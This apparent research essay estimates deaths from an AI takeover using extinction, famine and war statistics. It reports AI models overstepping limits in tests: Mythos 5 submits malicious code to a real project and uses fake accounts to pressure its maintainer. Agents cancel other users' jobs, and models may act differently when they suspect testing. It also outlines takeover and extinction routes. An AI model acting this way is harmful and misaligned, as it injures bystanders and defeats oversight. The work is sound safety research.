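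An AI with competitors could lose even more by protecting people. Suppose two equally large AIs each double in size every month until they have taken everything within reach. If one pauses for a month to protect people, it ends up with a third of the total instead of half. If both paused, together they would lose almost nothing, but they would need an agreement that each could trust.

An AI might also neglect to spare people, even if it saw some value in doing so. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations almost never do a good job of very small, cheap tasks unrelated to their other work. Singapore's colonial government, for example, saw some value in its forest reserves but still cut their budget and revoked nearly all of them. Greenblatt thinks such neglect is plausible but unlikely in AIs managing a vast industrial expansion.

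The human record only partly supports the argument that an AI would spare people because doing so would take a tiny share of its resources. Most people would pay something to prevent an extinction, but a planter who left a forest standing could not grow gambier on that land, and so gave up far more than a billionth of their income. When preventing an extinction was cheap, people often did act, but slowly. The rats on Lord Howe Island were eradicated only a century after they landed, too late to save five kinds of bird. Likewise, an AI that boiled the oceans before considering people's survival would act too late to save them.

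Preserving a species can also mean saving very few of its members. Biologists saved the Lord Howe stick insect by taking two pairs into captivity. Greenblatt notes that an AI slightly motivated to keep people alive might wreck the planet and keep them in a shelter. If it only wanted the human species to continue, it could save just a few thousand people. Nearly everyone would then die, but humans would not go extinct, which is one reason to estimate deaths and extinction separately.

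### Almost everyone or almost no one

John Clark Levin shares many of Greenblatt's premises but expects a more divided set of outcomes. He gives these probabilities for superintelligence in general, with or without a takeover:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Extinction, or a tiny remnant kept as if in a zoo | 29% |
| Between 1% and 99% of people die | 8% |
| Fewer than 1% of people die | 63% |

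Levin's main reason is that people would fight back. If an AI were about to boil the oceans, people would resist desperately, and either they would win or the AI would exterminate them to end the threat. Harm that began as a side effect would become targeted, as it did in the English Fens once the commoners started breaking the embankments. He also argues that hospitals, armies and supply chains keep deaths low, and that deaths rise very quickly once these fail. Few combinations of an AI's power and intentions would kill about half of humanity.

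His argument about resistance is strong for a slow takeover that leaves people with weapons and factories. It applies less well to Greenblatt's case, in which people lose effectively all power before most of the expansion happens. Past disasters have also often killed a middling share of a population, as in Namibia in 1904 and on Tikopia in 1953.

Levin concludes that if AI does take over, about 89 percent of people would die in expectation, against Greenblatt's 50. We can get the same figure from his table by assuming that none of the outcomes with few deaths involve a takeover, and that the middle group loses half of its people on average:

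$$\frac{29 + 8 \times 0.5}{29 + 8} \approx 0.89$$

If that is how he reached it, he has ruled out a takeover that leaves almost everyone alive. Greenblatt thinks such takeovers are quite possible, so the gap between their estimates may come mostly from this assumption.

### Dependence on people

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues rejected the comparison with extinctions altogether in a 2023 article in *Noema*, disputing the idea that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. They point out that the spread of land plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped cause the Late Devonian mass extinction. Three quarters of species died out, including many that were more intelligent than plants.

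They are right that intelligence doesn't decide who survives. But the plants killed other species without aiming at them, so the example makes death by side effect look more plausible. (Plants don't search for better plans, so under the definitions used here this was a natural hazard.)

One species can wipe out another by competing for resources, hunting it, or changing its environment. Richards and colleagues' second argument is that AI could do none of these by itself, because people supply its electricity, chips and buildings. A superintelligent AI would presumably understand this and try to keep people alive, much as people have reason to preserve the plants that produce their oxygen.

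They make an exception for an economy in which machines do everything from mining to chip-making. An AI might then decide that people are unnecessary or a drain on resources. They consider such an economy a long way off and expect people to have many chances to intervene before it arrives.

Greenblatt's estimate applies after a takeover, when AIs control Earth's resources and can expand industry themselves. The argument that AIs would depend on people is therefore mainly a reason to think a takeover is unlikely or distant, and is little help in estimating how many people would die in one. Being needed also protected people only slowly and unevenly during China's famine. AIs that needed a few million technicians would have no practical reason to feed everyone else.

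### RAND's study of deliberate extinction

In 2025 a team at RAND, an American research organisation, studied whether AI could kill every human. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, described the results in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team looked at nuclear war, engineered diseases and climate change, and found that extinction would be very hard to cause but not impossible.

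Detonating all of the roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors, because people are too spread out. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to rebuild the population. A combination of diseases could be deadlier, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Carbon dioxide alone wouldn't make the whole planet uninhabitable, but a few hundred million tonnes of much stronger greenhouse gases would, which is less than the mass of plastic people produce each year.

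The team concluded that an AI would need to adopt human extinction as an objective, gain control of the necessary weapons or factories, persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and keep operating without human support. Vermeer adds that none of the scenarios "could happen by accident".

The first requirement, that the AI has the objective of wiping out humanity, excludes indifferent harm. Vermeer says the team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried, not whether it would try. A similar requirement would exclude the extinction of the Lord Howe thrush, because the owner of the *Makambo* had no objective of wiping it out. The greenhouse gas result is still useful, because the gases would warm the planet just as much if they leaked from factories that an AI had built for something else. But only an enormous industry could leak that much, and while people were still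 in charge, they would probably notice and shut it down.

Critics of the study replied that an AI could gain control first and then take as long as it liked to cause extinction. They cited the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, which surrendered in 1940 after Germany bombed Rotterdam and killed about 1,150 people by the critics' count. One surrender is weak evidence about how the whole world would respond, and the Dutch army was already losing. But the order of events matters, because RAND's team asked how an AI could kill people who could still isolate themselves and fight back, whereas most of the deaths in Greenblatt's expansion scenario would come after people had lost that ability.

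### Attacking a stranger to finish a task

Experiments can already show how AI systems treat people outside their task. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise that required retrieving protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the model's safeguards against hacking. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

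In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its volunteer maintainer into accepting the code. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). The model wrongly described the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise.

AISI's researchers then tested whether better information would have stopped the attack (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They replayed the run in a simulation and edited the summary that served as the model's memory of its earlier work, adding up to 16 statements that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise, or that the model was on the real internet. When asked separately after about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would be harmful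 and outside its task. But when it resumed the task, it kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16 edits.

Warnings about the maintainer made no difference to Mythos 5, so its behaviour looks like disregard rather than the ignorance of the early frog traders. But the model kept arguing that the maintainer was simulated, which complicates this reading. For example, it treated a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. The clearly invalid arguments that the researchers found all favoured carrying on, which Järviniemi and colleagues call a form of motivated reasoning.

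A direct order worked much better than information. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could plausibly be from 3 to 31 percent. This suggests that an instruction influenced the model's behavior far more than harm to a stranger did.

They also tested eight models in 100 simulated exercises to see how often each would try to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task.

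| Model | Tried to deliver the code | Main reason when it stopped short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
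| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's score of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it couldn't see how to succeed. Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, and the researchers couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from this suspicion. GPT-6 Astra is also hard to judge, because in 89 percent of its runs it stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so it may have believed that nobody could get hurt.

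An AI agent published a personal attack on a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its code, to pressure him into changing his mind (Anthropic, 2026). This was targeted harm, used as a means, because the plan needed the maintainer to approve the code. Anyone else harmed by installing the altered software would have been a bystander in the stricter sense, because the plan did not require harming them.

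Such incidents seem to be rare so far. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts from its testing and training, which found four cases in which a model broke into real systems and nothing else as serious. All four happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. But in many of the transcripts the model had no internet access and couldn't have attacked real people online, so those transcripts are weak evidence of what it would have done with access.

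### Agents that share a budget

Taking too much of a shared resource is closer to indifferent harm than hacking is. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave AI agents separate users whose requests competed for a shared resource. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers each had an agent to run their jobs overnight, and the shared computing budget was too small for all the jobs. Teams of agents running Claude Opus 5 achieved 30 percent of the best possible result, even though they could message each other. A single Opus 5 agent working for all the researchers achieved 64 percent.

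Some agents helped their own users by harming others. The GPT and Qwen models cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 never did. Cancelling a job to free up the budget is targeted harm, since the job was in the way. Doing so usually raised the total value of the work completed, so an evaluator who looked only at that total would have approved.

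Much of the loss had other causes, though. Agents spent the budget on work they never finished, and as the teams grew, fewer of the agents did anything. In another setting, agents had to fit urgent patients into a full clinic schedule. Opus 5's agents often booked an urgent patient for a later day rather than move a routine appointment. The urgent patient suffered because the agent was reluctant to disturb someone else, which is almost the opposite of ignoring bystanders.

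At the clinic, three simple instructions raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, compared with 84.3 percent for a single agent without them. The agents were told to insist on same-day bookings, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call. This is relevant to Greenblatt's worry about AIs that compete because they cannot coordinate. Today's agents often coordinate badly by default. Paliskara and colleagues could fix much of that because they controlled the agents' instructions, which nobody would do after a takeover.

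### Measuring the price of concern

None of these experiments can rule out the slight concern that Greenblatt and Christiano rely on. Mythos 5 may have found no other way to finish its task, in which case sparing the maintainer would have meant giving up everything it was trying to achieve. Its behaviour shows that its concern for a stranger was too weak for that, but the concern could still have been strong enough to make it give up a billionth of what it was trying to achieve.

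A model that refuses to attack when someone is watching might behave differently once people could no longer threaten it. An AI that took over would probably be more capable than any of these models, and its training would have failed in some way that nobody had noticed.

Researchers could learn more by giving a model two routes to the same goal, one of which harms a bystander, and making the harmless route take 1 percent longer, then 10 percent longer, then twice as long. If a model took the harmful route to save 1 percent of its time, the argument that an AI would spare people because doing so takes so few resources would look much weaker. If it accepted long delays, that would be some evidence of concern that affects what it does as well as what it says. Even then, the smallest fractional delay anyone could test this way would be many thousands of times larger than a billionth.

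## What the cases share, where they differ and what follows for casualty statistics

Nobody can test how AI systems would treat people after a takeover, so forecasters rely on how people have treated other species and each other.

| Case | Did the agent know? | Did it need the victims? | Did harm grow with throughput? | Could the victims resist? | What stopped or slowed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
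| Singapore's forests | Partly, after early warnings | No | Yes | No | Little forest was left |
| Lord Howe's birds | No | No | No, one landing was enough | No | Eradication a century later |
| Chytrid fungus | Not before 1998 | Not the wild frogs | Only at first | Some species tolerated it | Tolerance in some survivors |
| China's famine | Mao had good reason to expect deaths | Yes, as farmers | Yes | Barely | The state took less grain and imported more |
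| Congo Free State | Yes | Yes, as rubber gatherers | Yes | Some fled or rebelled | Vines ran out, and foreign pressure grew |
| Bengal's famine | Yes, by mid-1943 | Mostly not | Partly | Barely | Army relief and a good harvest |

The cases differ mainly in whether the people causing the harm needed their victims (third column). China's planners and the Congo's rubber companies needed their victims' work, so they lost labor with each death. A planner who starved farmers collected less grain the next year. The planters, shipowners and frog traders lost nothing when a wild species died out, so a shrinking population of thrushes or frogs gave them no reason to change what they were doing.

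Being needed gave people only some protection. It did little in the Congo, where the rubber vines were running out anyway. Bengal is the exception among the human cases, because the war effort did not need most of the people who starved. They depended on outside help, as Lord Howe's birds did.

After an AI takeover, most of the reasons in the last column would no longer apply. AIs with their own factories wouldn't need workers, and no outside government could step in. People would have to rely on the AIs caring about them or wanting little that people also need.

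*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, repeats the warning that governments funded by AI would neglect their citizens, and cites oil-rich states as evidence. But two of its examples, Saudi Arabia and Oman, are fairly prosperous and spend a lot of oil money on their citizens, though the paper claims that most of those citizens live in abject poverty. Rulers who don't need people's labour may still fear unrest or want to be popular, but an AI that nobody could threaten would have less reason for either.

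The six cases can't show how often indifferent harm becomes severe, because all of them ended badly. Many ships must have stopped at islands without wiping out any birds, and a base rate has to include those visits too.

### Extinctions as a base rate for AI

In 2023 Freitas-Groff tried to estimate such a base rate by asking what usually happens to other species when a much more capable one appears. His main input is that half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) died out after people arrived, although researchers still dispute how much of that loss people caused.

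He then allowed for the possibility that people are unusual. There are eight living species of great ape, including people, and about 450 species of primate. As far as he knows, none of the other species has caused an extinction, so he divided the human figure by the number of species in each group. He did the same with the number of genera, which is four for great apes and 72 for primates.

| Input | Undivided | Average great ape | Average primate |
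|---|---|---|---|
| Megafauna species lost | 50% | 6.25% | 0.11% |
| Megafauna genera lost | 67% | 16.8% | 0.93% |
| Mammal species projected to die out within a century | 15.9% | 2.0% | 0.035% |

(The last row divides by numbers of species.) He also included invasive mammals. Each kind of predatory mammal people introduced to an island raised a bird species' chance of extinction there by about 0.6 percentage points, while introduced plant-eaters had no effect.

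People took thousands of years to do all this, so he had to decide how much of it an AI could do in 50 years. He gave weight to two assumptions. In one, the AI changes the world no faster than a biological species, and the human-based risk over 50 years is roughly zero. In the other, the AI does as much computation in that time as all human brains did up to the extinctions, and the full risk applies.

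His estimates for the 50 years after superhuman AI arrives have a weighted arithmetic mean of 6.69 percent and a geometric mean of 0.52 percent. The highest, 67 percent, is the undivided figure for megafauna genera. A more detailed part of the same document gives means of 8.24 and 0.91 percent, so the means are not precise to two decimal places.

The two kinds of mean differ so much because a few high estimates dominate an arithmetic mean, while very low ones pull a geometric mean down. With equal weight, the three figures for megafauna species (50, 6.25 and 0.11 percent) have an arithmetic mean of 18.8 percent. Freitas-Groff's geometric method, which multiplies the odds instead of adding the probabilities, gives 4.0 percent.

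### Why the denominator decides the answer

Dividing by 8 amounts to assuming that a new intelligent arrival has a 1 in 8 chance of being as destructive as people and is otherwise harmless. Dividing by 450 reduces that chance to about 1 in 450. The estimate is therefore a product:

$$P(\text{extinction}) = P(\text{AI is like people}) \times (\text{share of species people wiped out})$$

The fossil record gives evidence only about the second factor. The first factor, whether AI will dominate people as people dominate gorillas, is close to the question the forecaster wanted to answer.

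The right denominator depends on what the forecaster already assumes. Someone estimating deaths after a takeover has assumed that AI holds effectively all power, so the denominator should not include primates such as gorillas, which never took over a continent. Someone estimating the risk from AI in general also needs the probability that AI gains that power, but arguments about AI are a better source for it than a count of primates.

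The numerator has problems too. For the undivided figure, only one species is relevant. People reached Australia, the Americas and many islands separately, but the same species caused all the resulting episodes of extinction. We can't learn from them how different the extinctions would have been under another dominant species.

It also mixes hunting with side effects. Freitas-Groff acknowledges that predation and over-harvesting may be irrelevant to AI, but replies that these are all cases of a species expanding "without regard to neighboring species". This blurs a distinction that matters here, because mammoth hunters wanted mammoths, while an AI may have no use for people. Still, the resulting error is fairly small. If hunting caused half of the losses, excluding it would cut a 50 percent estimate to 25 percent, whereas switching from great apes to primates cuts the estimate by a factor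 of 56.

Another objection is that people, unlike mammoths and thrushes, can warn each other about a danger a decade away, offer to trade, or threaten to destroy something the AI wants. They also design the AI, which Freitas-Groff counts as a reason his estimates may be too high. This objection is strong for the period before a takeover. Afterwards people could still make offers, but talking did little for Bengal's villagers when they had almost nothing the government needed.

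Unlike the average large animal, people also live almost everywhere and eat almost anything, which should help them survive. The undivided figure is best treated as evidence that domination by another species can be very dangerous, and the divided figures as guesses about whether AI will dominate.

Freitas-Groff also estimated the share of resources AI would control. His averages ranged from roughly 16 to 26 percent depending on the method, far above his averages for extinction. Similarly, people have taken land from many more species than they have wiped out.

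### What 200,000 years of survival rule out

The risk from natural hazards is much easier to limit. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used only the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of extinction is a constant $\mu$, the chance of surviving $t$ years is

$$P(T \ge t) = e^{-\mu t}$$

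If the natural risk of human extinction were 1 in 14,000 a year, people would have had only about a one in a million chance of lasting 200,000 years, so the risk is almost certainly lower than that. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would have been one in ten, which makes that a likely upper limit. Using the whole history of the genus *Homo*, about two million years, lowers the likely limit to 1 in 870,000.

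This calculation may be biased, because only survivors can make it. Even if extinction were very likely, anyone who had escaped it would look back on an unbroken record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues answer that survivors of a high risk would usually have developed science early, and so would look back on a short record. In their main models, correcting for the bias at most roughly doubles the limits, and raises the strictest one by about a fifth. The correction would be large only if science could never have arisen much sooner than it did, which they find implausible, partly because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe.

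The three limits come to about 0.36, 0.06 and 0.006 percent over 50 years. Freitas-Groff's arithmetic mean is almost 20 times the highest limit, and his geometric mean is slightly above it.

This low natural risk doesn't show that the risk from AI is low. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues stress that their limits cover only risks that have stayed constant or declined. As an example of a risk that grew, they use President Kennedy's guess during the Cuban Missile Crisis that the odds of nuclear war were at least one in three. If he was right and one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the extinction risk that year was more than four times their highest limit.

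The same calculation would have been misleading for the Lord Howe thrush. If thrushes had lived on the island for 200,000 years, a statistician in 1917 would have correctly put their natural risk of extinction below 1 in 14,000 a year, yet they were extinct by 1924. Long survival is evidence about the dangers present during it, and people have never shared the planet with anything much more capable than themselves.

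### Why a single tail fits wars

Statistics on wars are more useful for forecasting, because wars keep happening and large ones seem to grow out of small ones. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) found that each further year of fighting has about a 10 percent chance of roughly doubling the yearly death toll and a 1 percent chance of raising it tenfold or more.

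They then simulated civil wars by drawing a length and a first-year death toll from the historical record and multiplying the toll each year by a randomly drawn factor. This reproduced the real spread of war sizes. Without escalation, the simulations produced too few wars with 1,000 to 100,000 battle deaths.

Civil wars tend to de-escalate once they pass about 500 deaths a year, but wars between states don't seem to. A war between states that has killed a million soldiers is about as likely to escalate as one that has killed ten thousand, so a single smooth curve can describe wars of both sizes. The evidence for this is weaker than for civil wars. Clauset's team had yearly figures for only 22 wars between states or outside a state's own territory. They also had to adapt the civil war model and try several versions before one matched closely.

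For wars between states since 1823 with at least 7,061 battle deaths, their fitted tail is

$$P(X \ge x) = \left(\frac{7061}{x}\right)^{0.53}$$

The Second World War killed about 16.6 million people in battle, according to the dataset. Under the formula, a war in this group has a 1.6 percent chance of being at least that large. The group contains about 50 wars, so we would expect 0.8 of them to be that large, and there was one.

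*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) reports that a model with unchanging risks fits the whole period since 1823, despite huge changes in population and weapons. It adds that the record is still too short to show whether efforts since 1945 to prevent large wars have worked.

No recorded war has come anywhere near killing everyone, so extinction estimates based on historical wars depend mostly on the curve forecasters extend. At eight billion deaths, the formula above gives a probability of about 1 in 1,600 for each large war. Grilo (2024), in *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, describes fitting 111 types of distribution to past war deaths as a share of world population and getting astronomically low yearly probabilities of extinction.

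When the exponent in the formula is below 1, as it is here, the heavy tail also makes the average death toll under the curve infinite, which is impossible. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) found a tail this heavy in 565 conflicts over two thousand years, and *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) reports equally heavy tails for deaths in major earthquakes and pandemics. The 2015 paper caps the toll of any war at the world's population. This makes the average finite, but it doesn't show whether the processes that produce ordinary wars could also kill everyone.

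### Harm that begins past a threshold

Deaths from indifferent harm can follow a very different pattern from war deaths. Suppose an AI-run industry occupies 0.01 percent of the world's usable land and doubles in size every year. Suppose also that feeding everyone takes at least 40 percent of the world's usable land, and that below this level the number of people who can be fed falls in proportion.

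| Year | Land the industry holds | Land left | People who can eat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 99.99% | Everyone |
| 5 | 0.3% | 99.7% | Everyone |
| 10 | 10% | 90% | Everyone |
| 12 | 41% | 59% | Everyone |
| 13 | 82% | 18% | 45% |

Nobody starves for twelve years, but a year later there is food for less than half of the population. A forecaster who recorded only deaths would have no data from which to estimate the tail of the distribution until it was too late to act.

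Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, describes losses of this kind with a simple formula. If $a$ measures something like an AI system's resources and $a_c$ is the critical level, the loss is

$$Y = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a < a_c \\ g(a) & \text{if } a \ge a_c \end{cases}$$

where $g(a)$ can be very large. A forecast of catastrophic loss then depends mainly on the chance that $a$ passes $a_c$, and the history of small losses is little help. The formula is useful, but Perrier's main theorem is shakier. Its proof assumes at one step that the largest losses occur just past the threshold, and at another that losses grow with distance from it.

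The land example is deliberately extreme. Human appropriation of plant growth took most of the twentieth century to double. An industry that doubled every 25 years would need 75 years to go from 10 percent of the land to 82. That would leave plenty of time for people to object and for governments to act, if they still had the power. The threshold is most dangerous when growth is fast compared with people's ability to respond.

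Real deaths would probably start earlier too. In one of the more extreme scenarios in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, so even necessities might become harder to afford while the economy keeps growing. The poorest people would probably go hungry first, as Bengal's farm labourers did when war workers could pay more for rice. Those deaths might be a warning, although event catalogues often miss gradual harm.

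Measurements of land use would give a much earlier warning. By year five of the example, the industry is 32 times its original size, and anyone plotting its growth could see where it is heading. For harm that rises with throughput, the land and energy an industry uses are therefore better data than the number of people it has killed so far.

This would not have worked on Lord Howe Island, where a single accident that brought rats ashore was enough to cause extinctions. If an AI catastrophe could start in a similar way, for example with a self-copying program that nobody could remove, neither deaths nor land use would indicate it in advance.

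### How mixing kinds of harm can give two peaks

When different processes produce small and large events, one curve may not describe both. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, suggests a mixture of two distributions for AI systems that replace older machines, such as robots in a warehouse. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the loss comes from the known distribution for the older machines, and with a small probability $\varepsilon$ it comes from one with a much heavier tail. Experts have to guess $\varepsilon$ at first, because there are few records of AI failures.

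The same method works for the three kinds of harm that agents do. The numbers in the next table are invented. In it, 60 percent of AI disasters that kill at least 1,000 people are targeted harm, 20 percent are harm as a means and 20 percent are indifferent harm.

| Deaths | Targeted | As a means | Indifferent | All disasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 90% | 80% | 80% | 86% |
| 100,000 to 10 million | 9% | 18% | 9% | 10.8% |
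| 10 million to 1 billion | 0.9% | 2% | 1% | 1.1% |
| Over 1 billion | 0.1% | 0% | 10% | 2.1% |

The casualty distribution for targeted harm has a smooth tail here, roughly like that for wars between states. Harm used as a means to an end can be terrible, as in China, but an agent that needs its victims has a reason to stop before killing nearly everyone. Indifferent harm usually stays below a threshold but passes it in one case out of ten.

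In the mixture, a disaster that kills more than a billion people is about twice as likely as one that kills between 10 million and a billion. Indifferent harm causes nearly all of the disasters that kill more than a billion, although it makes up only a fifth of disasters overall.

A forecaster could easily miss the upper peak. There is a 54 percent chance that none of the first 30 disasters kills more than a billion people. Extending a smooth tail from the smaller disasters would then put the chance of such a toll at about 0.1 percent, a twentieth of the true figure. Even the 54 percent figure is optimistic, because it treats the 30 disasters as independent draws. If they all happened before AI systems controlled much industry, none could have killed that many people.

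The upper peak would disappear, however, if indifferent harm passed a billion deaths in 1 percent of cases instead of 10 and the other 9 percent moved to the smallest size. Levin's estimates for superintelligence do have two peaks, because he expects few outcomes in between. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt gives those outcomes more probability, but about half of the expected deaths from industrial expansion still come from outcomes in which everyone dies.

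*Dragon-kings* (2012) describes Didier Sornette's idea that some extreme events, called dragon-kings, have causes of their own and belong to a different population from the rest, so a curve fitted to ordinary events misses them. Financial crashes are the best-known examples. *New horizon in the statistical physics of earthquakes* (2024) explains that the largest falls in financial markets lie well above the curve that fits 99 percent of falls. Researchers can see this because markets have fallen many times, but they could not find such a pattern for a catastrophe that can happen only once.

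### When a fitted tail would still serve

Fitting a tail to casualty data would still be sensible for many harms from AI. Hospitals, factories and car makers may report hundreds of deaths from faulty AI systems, and if small and large accidents have the same causes, an insurer could use the small ones to price cover for the large ones. The same applies to attacks in which people use AI much as they used earlier weapons.

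Errors in the exponent also matter more the further the forecaster extends the curve. With the tail that fits wars between states, an event ten times as deadly as the largest on record is about 30 percent as likely as one that matches the record. A moderate error in the exponent changes that figure only somewhat. The same error matters far more when the curve is extended almost 500-fold, from the Second World War's battle deaths to everyone alive.

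A good fit does not show that all the events share a cause. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (2016) fits one power law to the combined deaths from floods, droughts, epidemics, transport accidents and other disasters, with an exponent close to the one for wars. The combined data look smooth even though these disasters have little in common. A forecaster should therefore also ask whether the causes of the recorded deaths could produce the much larger toll being forecast.

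Past deaths from AI could stop being a reliable guide to future deaths while the data still look reassuring. If AI systems begin to run mines, farms and power stations without people, deaths recorded before then will have come from systems that people could still switch off. Forecasters would then have to stop relying on the curve drawn from those deaths, even if it had matched the data every year until then.
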